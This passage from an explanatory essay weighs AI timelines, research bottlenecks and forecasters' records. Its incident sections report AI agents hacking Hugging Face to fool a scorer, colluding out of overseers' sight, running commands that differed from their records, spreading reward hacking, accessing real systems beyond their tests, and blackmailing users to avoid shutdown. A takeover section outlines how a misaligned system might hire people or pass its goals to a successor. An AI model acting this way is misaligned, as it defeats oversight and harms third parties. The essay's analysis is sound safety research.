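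These models were much smaller than today's best, and a computer could check the answers in all six of Cheng's areas, so his results are weak evidence about diplomacy or management. They do suggest that reinforcement learning carries over best to subjects a model has already read a lot about. If so, law, which has an enormous written record, would be easier to automate than jobs that people learn mainly by watching one another. METR's exercises in judgement test hard-to-check work more directly, and newer models did better on them. But developers change many things between models, so nobody can tell how much of that improvement came from practice on verifiable tasks.

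### Why the step could be long

A program can pass or fail its tests within seconds, while a diplomat may wait ten years to find out whether a treaty worked. No company could train a model by having it negotiate a million treaties and rewarding the successful attempts. Human diplomats face the same delay but become good at their jobs after only a few negotiations. Slow feedback is therefore a serious obstacle for systems that learn as inefficiently as present ones, but a much smaller one if Kokotajlo is right that this inefficiency will soon disappear.

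In other fields the necessary information does not exist until somebody collects it. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) examined about 207,000 research sessions with Claude. According to a Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), gathering data takes 28.6% of research time but makes up only about 12% of the sessions. People used Claude least for data that someone has to collect physically, such as clinical and biochemical measurements. Language models classified the sessions and, in a test, got the task wrong about three times in ten, but the broad pattern hardly changed when Anthropic kept only the high-confidence classifications.

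Experts also know things that nobody has written down. A cell biologist may notice that a culture looks unhealthy before any instrument detects a problem, and an experienced civil servant may know which colleague will quietly block a proposal. AI companies could record people at work or place AI agents in their offices, but they would need permission from many employers, some of whom would not want to train their own replacements.

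An example from the physicist Matthew Schwartz supports both sides. In *Claude-shaped science*, an article for Anthropic's website, Schwartz (2026) describes using Claude to build BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations. Similar calculations occur in very different sciences, and Claude found connections to ecology, population genetics and about a dozen other fields. Few human physicists could have done that. Many of the connections, though correct, were scientifically unremarkable, so Schwartz brought in experts from those fields to steer the work towards questions that mattered to them. Claude's mathematical skill carried over easily to these fields, but without a sense of which calculations were worth doing.

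### What happens when only one stage gets faster

Some work would take time even for an AI that had learned every field. Suppose a ten-year research project involves five years of reading, planning and analysis and five years of physical experiments. AI would speed up the reading, planning and analysis, but the experiments would still take five years.

| Speed-up of the desk work | Length of the whole project | Overall speed-up |
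|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7.5 years | 1.3 |
| 10 times | 5.5 years | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 5.05 years | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | 5 years | 2 |

However clever the AI becomes, the project still takes five years, so the overall speed-up cannot exceed 2. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If *u* is the share of the work that stays the same and the rest becomes *k* times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (*u* + (1 − *u*) / *k*),

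which can never be more than 1/*u*.

The rule assumes that the slow part stays the same size, but better thinking could shrink it. If one in ten experiments now gives a useful result and AI raises this to one in five, a laboratory would need half as many experiments for each discovery. A company could also run many projects side by side. Each would still take five years, but more would finish every year if the company could pay for the laboratories.

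Anthropic has modelled how much more research scientists could do on the same budget if AI took over all the non-physical work. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that output would rise 15- to 16-fold in some computational fields but only three- to fourfold in laboratory sciences such as biology and chemistry, where physical work takes about 40% of researchers' time. If that 40% could not be sped up, Amdahl's law would limit the gain to 2.5-fold. The estimate of three- to fourfold could still be right if, for example, physical work takes a smaller share of the budget than of the time. If present AI were widely adopted, the model estimates that output would be about 2.0 times its current level in computer science and 1.4 times in chemistry. All these figures are scenarios, and they leave out some equipment and material costs.

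There are signs that the slow stages of research are already holding scientists back. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) studied 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage, such as experiments or data collection.

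Hall also quotes Codreanu as saying that 46% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. Checking takes much more work in some fields than in others, since formal rules are enough to check a proof, but researchers have to make a newly designed protein and test it in a living system. Automated laboratories could help, but James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that they are expensive and mostly limited to some kinds of chemistry. Experiments on animals are much harder to automate.

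The survey has weaknesses. Codreanu and colleagues recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted keen users of AI, and people often misjudge how much time AI saves them. A longer list of untested ideas is also not necessarily bad, because a laboratory can choose the most promising ones. Still, the change is in the direction that Amdahl's law predicts.

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, give another reason to expect uneven gains. They analysed how 1,819 academic scientists used ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. The scientists followed up on about a third of the answers, to check, clarify or revise them, and did so more often when a request needed more expertise.

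All of this matters more for what a TED-AI could accomplish than for when one could exist. To count as a TED-AI, a system has to be as good as the best biologists at the cognitive part of biology, but it does not have to finish a clinical trial. Slow experiments would delay the arrival of such a system only if it had to run them to learn to think like a leading biologist. The best human biologists learned from one career's worth of experiments and from other people's published results, so a system that learned as efficiently as they did would not need much more. Testing the cures it designed might still take years.

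### The economic effect so far

If AI were already close to matching experts in every field, this might show in economic statistics. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate that building data centres had raised gross domestic product (GDP) by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Spending had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which does not add to American output. He estimated that data centre construction and the accompanying stock market boom had together raised GDP by about 0.6%.

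These numbers measure the effects of companies buying computers and shareholders feeling richer, not the value of the work that AI does. Furman left any productivity gains out of his simulation because the signs of them are "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that the recent rise in productivity growth probably has older causes. They did most of their analysis in June, before this autumn's models came out.

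The small effect is evidence against the view that present AI can already do most office work, but it is only weak evidence about the step from SAR to TED-AI. Firms take years to reorganise around a new technology, as Narayanan and Kapoor stress, and people who expect AI companies to automate their own research first would also predict modest effects on everyone else in 2026.

### How broad a system would have to be to threaten human control

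Paul Christiano argued in his interview with Patel that people might be unable to control even a system trained entirely inside a data centre. Ord doubts that such a system could transform the economy straight away. Both could be right, because a system might need only a few skills to overpower people, but it would need thousands to run an economy.

Skill with software would give an AI considerable power. A system that could break into computers could copy itself, steal money and read its opponents' messages. It could pay people to do physical work, and many people already work for companies whose owners they have never met. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will not become unusually persuasive, it could still hire people, since most will do a job that seems harmless if they are paid an ordinary salary.

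The ability to act in the physical world matters more to whether people would survive. Computers need electricity, spare parts and new chips, and AI is still poor at controlling robots. A system that killed everyone before it had machines to replace them would soon stop running, so it would have a strong reason to keep people alive and working. But people could keep the power stations running and still have no say in how the electricity was used.

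If a narrow AI system tried to seize power, ignorance would be the most likely reason for it to fail. It would have to deal with soldiers, judges, bankers and rival AI systems, and one serious misjudgement about any of them could expose the plan. People would also adapt once they noticed the attempt. A system that excelled at research and programming but understood politics no better than an average graduate could do terrible damage, for instance by disabling hospitals or helping to design a pathogen, without managing to take power.

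The safer option for a SAR with harmful goals would be to keep doing its job. Its developers would have asked it to build a more capable successor, and it could try to give that successor its own goals along with the expertise it lacked. A long gap between SAR and TED-AI would give people extra time to prepare, but they could rely on that time only if they could check the research that AI was doing for them.

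## Whether more capable systems would stay under control

In 2026, several AI systems broke rules people had set for them, and researchers have studied some of these incidents closely. The incidents are fairly good evidence on two premises of the loss-of-control argument, that training can produce goals developers did not intend and that similar means are useful for different goals. They are much weaker evidence on whether a more capable system would try to take power, or would succeed.

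### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a program through a specified weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. One of them set up a message board that the others could find, although the agents were supposed to work in isolation.

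*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR and Redwood Research, reconstructs what happened next. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. However, they expected the scoring program to read the record of their work and reject any flag they had got by cheating, so hundreds of them collaborated on ways to fool it. They broke into Hugging Face mostly to look for clues about how the program worked, rather than to get the answers. OpenAI had not set up the check they expected, so the simple cheat would have worked.

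The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Even so, of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. They generally reasoned that it would help the group's research into cheating. This fits Bostrom's point that a system can understand what people consider wrong without acting on that understanding.

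The incident also fits the idea of instrumental convergence, since agents with many different tasks all sought information, access and control over the scoring. Survival mattered less to them than Bostrom's list might suggest. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. Bostrom's theory allows for this, since it treats survival only as a means to other goals.

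About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained false records, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. All the examples they saw were small tests. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a short summary that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, since their target was the automated scorer. This is reassuring about the agents' motives but less so about what they could do, because a person reading the transcripts would have seen the same false records.

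### The limits of the inquiry

OpenAI restricted the investigators to seven questions and a short period, and nearly all their data came from 7–13 July. They could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI has said that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that they continued to compromise its systems after 13 July.

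The investigators could not run the main model involved, an internal prototype that OpenAI had since shut down. According to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, the prototype powered 95% of the agents that took part in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest, and both models ran without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators said they had noted any removals that mattered to their conclusions.

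The three investigators had far too much material to read in their six days at OpenAI's offices, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case an AI analyst failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. A second AI analyst, asked to check, suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too worrying. The investigators had no specific evidence that either did this on purpose. A commenter on the report's page on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, objected that this method would fail completely if the models really were conspiring. This is a strong objection, and it also applies to companies' routine monitoring, which uses AI to watch AI.

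Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. For the argument about control, this may be the most troubling fact in the case, because the agents were making little effort to hide from people.

### Claude models in cybersecurity tests

Anthropic's models have behaved in similar ways on a smaller scale. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and without the safeguards of released models. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

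Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to it. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic called such incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

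The letter had a point, since attacking what looks like a pretend target is less worrying than knowingly attacking a real one. But the setup error explains only how the models reached real systems. It leaves open whether they should have noticed that the systems were real and stopped. It also does not apply to the British test, where the institute had deliberately turned on internet access.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

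OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, after the model did badly on alignment tests. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do in pursuit of a task. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the model was supposed to be much better at working without human help. Deception would matter more in such a model because people would check its work less often.

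The tests worked in this case, and OpenAI gave up a valuable release because of the results. Jackson credits the company for that but thinks a private company should not make this decision alone. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but the release alone does not show whether OpenAI removed what made GPT-6.1 deceptive or only reduced the signs that its tests could detect.

### How cheating spreads between agents

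The agents at Hugging Face influenced one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied that kind of influence under controlled conditions. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, each given a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code specially to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

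In many of the experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work before submitting their own. What they found there made an enormous difference:

| What the agents could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because they worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |

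The rows come from separate experiments, so the small difference between 7% and 4% means little, but the jump to 94% is far too large to be explained by differences in design. Agents also cheated without an example to copy. In teams whose record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, apparently because their instructions said that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid removed that statement, only 4 of 68 agents cheated.

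Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. Agents may take an accepted cheat as permission, and they often gave the acceptance as their reason for copying it. A cheat also shows agents a method, which would explain why they copied rejected cheats too. Neither explanation requires the agents to have a hidden goal. An agent that treats its team's record as a guide to what people really want has misunderstood its instructions, and a developer could reasonably hope to correct that mistake.

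Other results show that warnings from honest agents can limit the spread of cheating. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning cut this to 12, and two cut it to 2. But once a cheat was marked as accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, it rose to only 12%. When the same networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

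That last result counts against the idea that one cheat permanently corrupts a group. But in a different experiment, after seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. All the experiments used programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so the percentages are not estimates of how often agents cheat in real work.

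It is also unclear how much of the Hugging Face attack was due to this kind of spread. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents probably found the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have gathered misbehaving agents more than it created them. The foundation knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the others. In a Google DeepMind study of 100 agents working on proofs, however, about 24% objected when fake proofs spread, by warning others, auditing the fakes or filing complaints, according to the technology site tbreak. They could not enforce the rules, so the cheating continued.

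### The evidence that present models are safe

None of these systems came close to permanently escaping human control. METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but its agreement covered only the dangers of automating AI research. METR's opinion of these models is the most informed from outside the company, because it had seen a private version of Anthropic's risk report and a great deal of other internal data.

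Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined misalignment in a separate METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call the review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. Mowshowitz's summary is that the reviewers question the report's methodology but affirm that the risk is low.

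Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has missed. One supporting claim is that they are unlikely to be very good at acting in secret. This is a fair argument about the models of July, but it relies on their limited ability and will lose force as models improve. Anthropic acknowledges related limitations: relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and models may recognise tests more often than the company thinks. It also raised its rating for this risk from "very low" to "low", as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes.

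Ordinary use provides another kind of evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Claude Opus 4.6 in March and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It was more confident in this conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts, many of them from tests and training, and found the four known break-ins again and nothing else as serious.

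A clean record is some evidence of safety, but it cannot rule out rare failures. If a model completes *n* independent tasks without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). A million clean tasks are compatible with a rate of 3 failures per million, or 3,000 per billion. The calculation also assumes that somebody would have noticed each failure. In a small test of detection, Anthropic's scan found all four known incidents, but a scan that missed half of such incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen.

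The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large international group of experts chaired by Yoshua Bengio, came out in February, before any of this summer's incidents became public. It judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. It also warned that models were increasingly able to tell tests from real use.

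METR's *Progress Report* (2026) went further a few months later. After METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the report concluded that agents there plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. This is consistent with the international report, because a company that discovered such a group could probably still shut it down.

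### Whether misbehaviour rises with capability

To properly assess whether more capable systems would stay under control, researchers would have to give many generations of models the same test, in conditions the models could not distinguish from real work. So far there are only scattered comparisons, and their results conflict.

GPT-6.1 Astra was meant to be more capable than its predecessors and was also more deceptive. Anthropic's models suggest that greater capability need not bring more deception. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites a different study in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The settings differed, so the contrast between the two Claude models may not show that Anthropic improved them. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6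 Terra cheated more often than the 2025 model GPT-4.1 when neither had seen an example (17% against 9%), but less often after seeing one accepted cheat (58% against 86%).

How a company trains a model therefore seems to matter a lot, and more capable models do not automatically behave worse. But a falling rate of misbehaviour would not necessarily make people safer. If a new model misbehaved half as often per task as the old one, but companies gave it ten times as many tasks, there would be five times as many incidents. Each incident could also do more damage, because a more capable model can get further before anyone stops it.

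Greater capability can also reveal an existing tendency. A weak agent given an impossible task might try a crude cheat and give up, while the agents in July could attack another company's servers. The behaviour would be much worse even if the disposition to get a passing score by any available means had not changed.

### Ordinary faults or early warnings

One reading is that these were engineering faults of the kind every new technology has. OpenAI gave impossible tasks to agents trained to be persistent, removed their safeguards and failed to isolate them properly. The prototype behind most of the attack was never intended for release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Each of these mistakes has an obvious remedy. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access, OpenAI shut down the prototype, and its later tests stopped GPT-6.1 Astra before the public could use it.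 This is roughly what we would expect if AI is a normal technology, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue.

The other reading is that the incidents are early forms of what Bostrom and others predicted. Training rewarded agents for passing, and they pursued a passing score in ways their developers had not foreseen, which included acquiring access, recruiting help and falsifying records. People found out because the agents were not trying to fool them. A more capable system that expected people to interfere would have a reason to hide and would be better at it. Models have shown this inclination in simulations. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues reported models that would blackmail a user to avoid shutdown and, more recently, models that covertly changed code. They set up these scenarios to look for bad behaviour, so the results do not show how often it would happen in practice.

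The two readings are more compatible than they sound. Better isolation would probably have prevented the July attack, but it would not have changed what the agents would do given the chance. The incidents make it hard to maintain that AI systems' pursuit of unintended goals and of power over their surroundings is only speculation. Yet the agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing the investigators reported shows a plan beyond that. This behavior is far from that of a system that waits for years to take control of a society.

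The view that these are ordinary faults would gain support if misbehaviour became rarer from one generation of models to the next, even on unfamiliar tasks and when models have more freedom, or if a fix made after one incident also prevented different kinds of cheating elsewhere. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate why agents misbehaved in the worst ones. It would also support this view if such investigations kept finding that agents had only been trying to finish a task and stopped once they had.

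The warning-sign view would gain support if the same behaviour returned in new forms after each fix, or if models behaved well only when they recognised a test. It would gain even more support if agents kept unauthorised systems running after their tasks had ended, if agents directed their deception at people, or if incidents took increasingly long to discover.

Reported incidents could fall because models misbehave less or because they hide it better. To help tell which, companies could plant examples of misbehaviour and count how many their monitors catch. If the monitors caught 90 of 100 planted cases and 9 real ones, there would probably be about 10 real cases in all. That estimate would be far too low if real misbehaviour were harder to detect than the planted cases.

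## What forecasts say and how far to trust them

People who follow AI closely tend to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the early 2030s, while larger and more mixed groups of experts tend to say around 2050. Few surveys ask about superintelligence, which would presumably come later. Over the past two years, nearly every group has underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests, which is a reason to take the earlier dates seriously. But no prediction of AGI has come true yet, so no forecaster has a proven record on it.

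### What each group predicts

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) collects forecasts every month from a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy (Tetlock and Karger, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). LEAP also questions members of the public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events over shorter periods. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports what they said about AGI between 20 April and 11 May.

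80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* gives figures from February 2026 for Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. That month, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields answered a survey before a private conference. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) is older but is the largest survey of AI researchers, and it surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues.

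| Group | Date of forecast | Event | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most LEAP panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus users | February 2026 | One AI system passes four tests, including one of robotics | 2033 |
| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | AI could do over 90% of the jobs of 2025 better and more cheaply than people | 2033 |
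| 2,778 AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| 2,778 AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines could do every job better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |

LEAP sets a high standard for AGI. The system has to be for sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. It also has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. A company could have a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) years before most of the panel agreed that a system met this standard.

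LEAP's dates also need converting before they can be compared with the others, because they assume that AGI arrives before 2100. Both experts and superforecasters thought that 80% likely. On that assumption, the experts put the chance of AGI at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall chances of about 20%, 40% and 60%, so the overall chance doesn't pass 50% until the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the medians for the two questions may come from different people.

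The Metaculus definition of AGI is both too strict and too lenient. A system that could do every office job might fail its robotics test, while a system could pass all four tests without being able to finish a long project or have an original scientific idea. In 2020 Metaculus users thought AGI was about 50 years away. They then brought the date much closer, although they pushed it back by two years in the year to February 2026.

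### How much the wording matters

The last two rows of the table come from the same survey, yet their dates are 69 years apart. A job is a bundle of tasks, so a machine better than people at every task should be able to do every job. 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have imagined people keeping some jobs, such as the priesthood. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, says that the question about jobs requires AI to be in actual use.

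Neither explanation fits the instructions in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which were to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt, and to ignore any part of a job in which being human is an advantage in itself. Respondents may have overlooked those instructions. More likely, many had never thought hard about either question, and "all jobs" brought to mind more obstacles than "all tasks" did.

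Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts asked some respondents how likely an event was within a given number of years, and others by what year it would have a given chance of happening. People asked the first way tend to predict later dates. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such differences shift forecasts by 10 to 15 years, even when the event is defined the same way.

The headline date also depends on how analysts combine the answers. Each respondent gave only three pairs of years and probabilities. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and then merge the curves. Both steps involve judgement. If three researchers give median dates of 2035, 2050 and 2200, for example, the middle date is 2050 but the average is 2095.

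Researchers' dates have also changed without any clear pattern. Experts surveyed in 2012 and 2013 gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence around 2040–2050, much the same as LEAP's experts do now. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), researchers newly contacted in 2019 gave 2060 for human-level AI, close to the 2016 result. But those who had already answered in 2016 moved their date from 2062 to 2076, shortly before GPT-3 came out.

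The next big change went the other way. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for machines doing every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for every job moved from 2164 to 2116. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. AI Impacts also questioned people from six venues in 2023, compared with two in 2022, so some of the difference could have come from asking different people. The forecast for every job moved by 48 years in 14 months, so it was too imprecise to plan around.

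### How past forecasts have turned out

In spring 2026 LEAP asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. When the survey opened, the longest such task was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

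The experts had expected time horizons to double about every seven months, although horizons had recently been doubling about every four. At the faster rate, the longest horizon would exceed six hours by the end of the year. The experts also expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030, but if horizons doubled every four months from Mythos Preview's figure, they would reach eight hours in autumn 2026. One strong model does not prove a trend, and METR's figures are uncertain, but the experts seem to have assumed a slowdown that had not begun.

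Benjamin Todd found the same pattern in many other forecasts when he compared 18 months of AI progress with predictions by several groups (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when these executives said something would happen in six months, it was sensible to expect it in six to 18 months.

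The forecasts about mathematics were the furthest off. When AI Impacts repeated its survey in December 2024, the median answer of over 1,000 researchers was that AI would first solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its agents, to one of the prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem. LEAP's experts had given a 60% chance of AI solving such a problem, or substantially helping to, by 2040. Todd himself had put the chance by the end of 2027 at 7%.

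He also made formal forecasts for LEAP in August 2025, predicting that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had reached 94% by September 2026. He gives two reasons for such errors. AI had begun improving faster in 2024, but he assumed it would partly return to its old pace. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as similar to one from 10% to 12%, but if scores double at a steady rate, it corresponds to one from 10% to 20%.

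Todd has a stake in this conclusion because he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he openly scores his own mistakes. A larger problem is that most of the forecasts he could check concerned benchmarks, where AI is strongest. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or gross domestic product by now. Their record is therefore a reason to expect progress on tasks that can be graded to come sooner than they predict, but it is much weaker evidence of when AI will do every professional's job.

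Famous predictions by individuals look worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five by September and judged only one correct, that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses included claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code by 2025 and be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The sample is tiny, and famous predictions are probably bolder than most. These results are also compatible with Todd's rule, because a prediction can miss its deadline and come true soon afterwards, as the one about code now has at many companies.

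Some much older forecasts look better. In 1999, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that AI would reach human-level intelligence by 2029. Since 2001, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has given it a 50% chance of doing so by 2028. Both relied partly on comparing the growth of computing power with the power of the brain. But in 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec used similar reasoning to predict human-level AI by 2010. People remember the forecasters who now seem right, so it is hard to judge how well this method works.

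### How AI 2027 compares with events

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, made unusually specific predictions. The project graded them by comparing the pace of real events with the pace in the scenario. For example, the scenario had an AI company worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in about October, six months after publication, so on this measure events moved at roughly a third of the predicted speed.

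In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that the quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace on average. They had expected a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue reached $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, including one that AI assistants would struggle to attract widespread use.

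Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own predictions, and some of their choices affected the result. They averaged within categories first, which gave an overall figure of 65%, whereas a simple average of the individual predictions gives 75%. They also found an error in a graph published with the scenario. Coding time horizons had advanced at 66% of the pace on that graph but at 104% of the pace in a corrected version. By July 2026, with more data, they had raised the overall figure to about 75%, and in August they gave a range of 70–90%.

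This is a good result for a story that many readers dismissed as science fiction, but it is incomplete because the story's most dramatic claims concern 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, the story's jump from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. But progress in 2025 cannot confirm that such a jump will happen at all.

### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

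The project has moved its forecast dates both earlier and later. In April 2025 its models predicted a "superhuman coder", a milestone similar to the automated coder, in 2027 or 2028. Eli Lifland did not fully trust those models, and his own estimate was 2030. In December the project released a new model, after which his median moved to 2032. The table shows subsequent median dates for the automated coder.

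| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 | A new model, with less help from AI along the way |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons and more capable coding agents |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods based on uplift and revenue |

Most of the delay in December came from repairing the model, not from disappointing news about AI. With Lifland's typical settings, the date moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributed about two of those five years to a lower estimate of how much AI assistance would help. The old model's makers had unknowingly assumed that software improvements would not get harder to find, and a bug also exaggerated how much AI would help. Another year came from including the computing power needed for experiments,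 which the old model omitted.

The April update, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), shortened the estimated doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This threshold is a guess, since nobody has seen an automated coder.

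A sound forecast can change often. Suppose a forecaster thinks next month's news is equally likely to raise the chance of some event to 70% or lower it to 30%. The right figure today is 50%, and it will certainly change. But if the forecaster could predict that the figure would rise on average, it should already be higher. Repeated revisions in one direction therefore suggest that forecasters are reacting too slowly. The project moved its dates later and then earlier, so its revisions do not show that problem.

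The project's revisions show how much its dates depend on the structure of its model. Correcting mistakes moved the date further than a year of evidence had. In November the group moved its forecast again, to a SAR in 2027, after METR's report implied that AI was speeding up research five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. The project's track record makes its forecasts worth reading, but a reader should use a wider range of dates than any single update suggests.

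### Why arguing has not closed the gap

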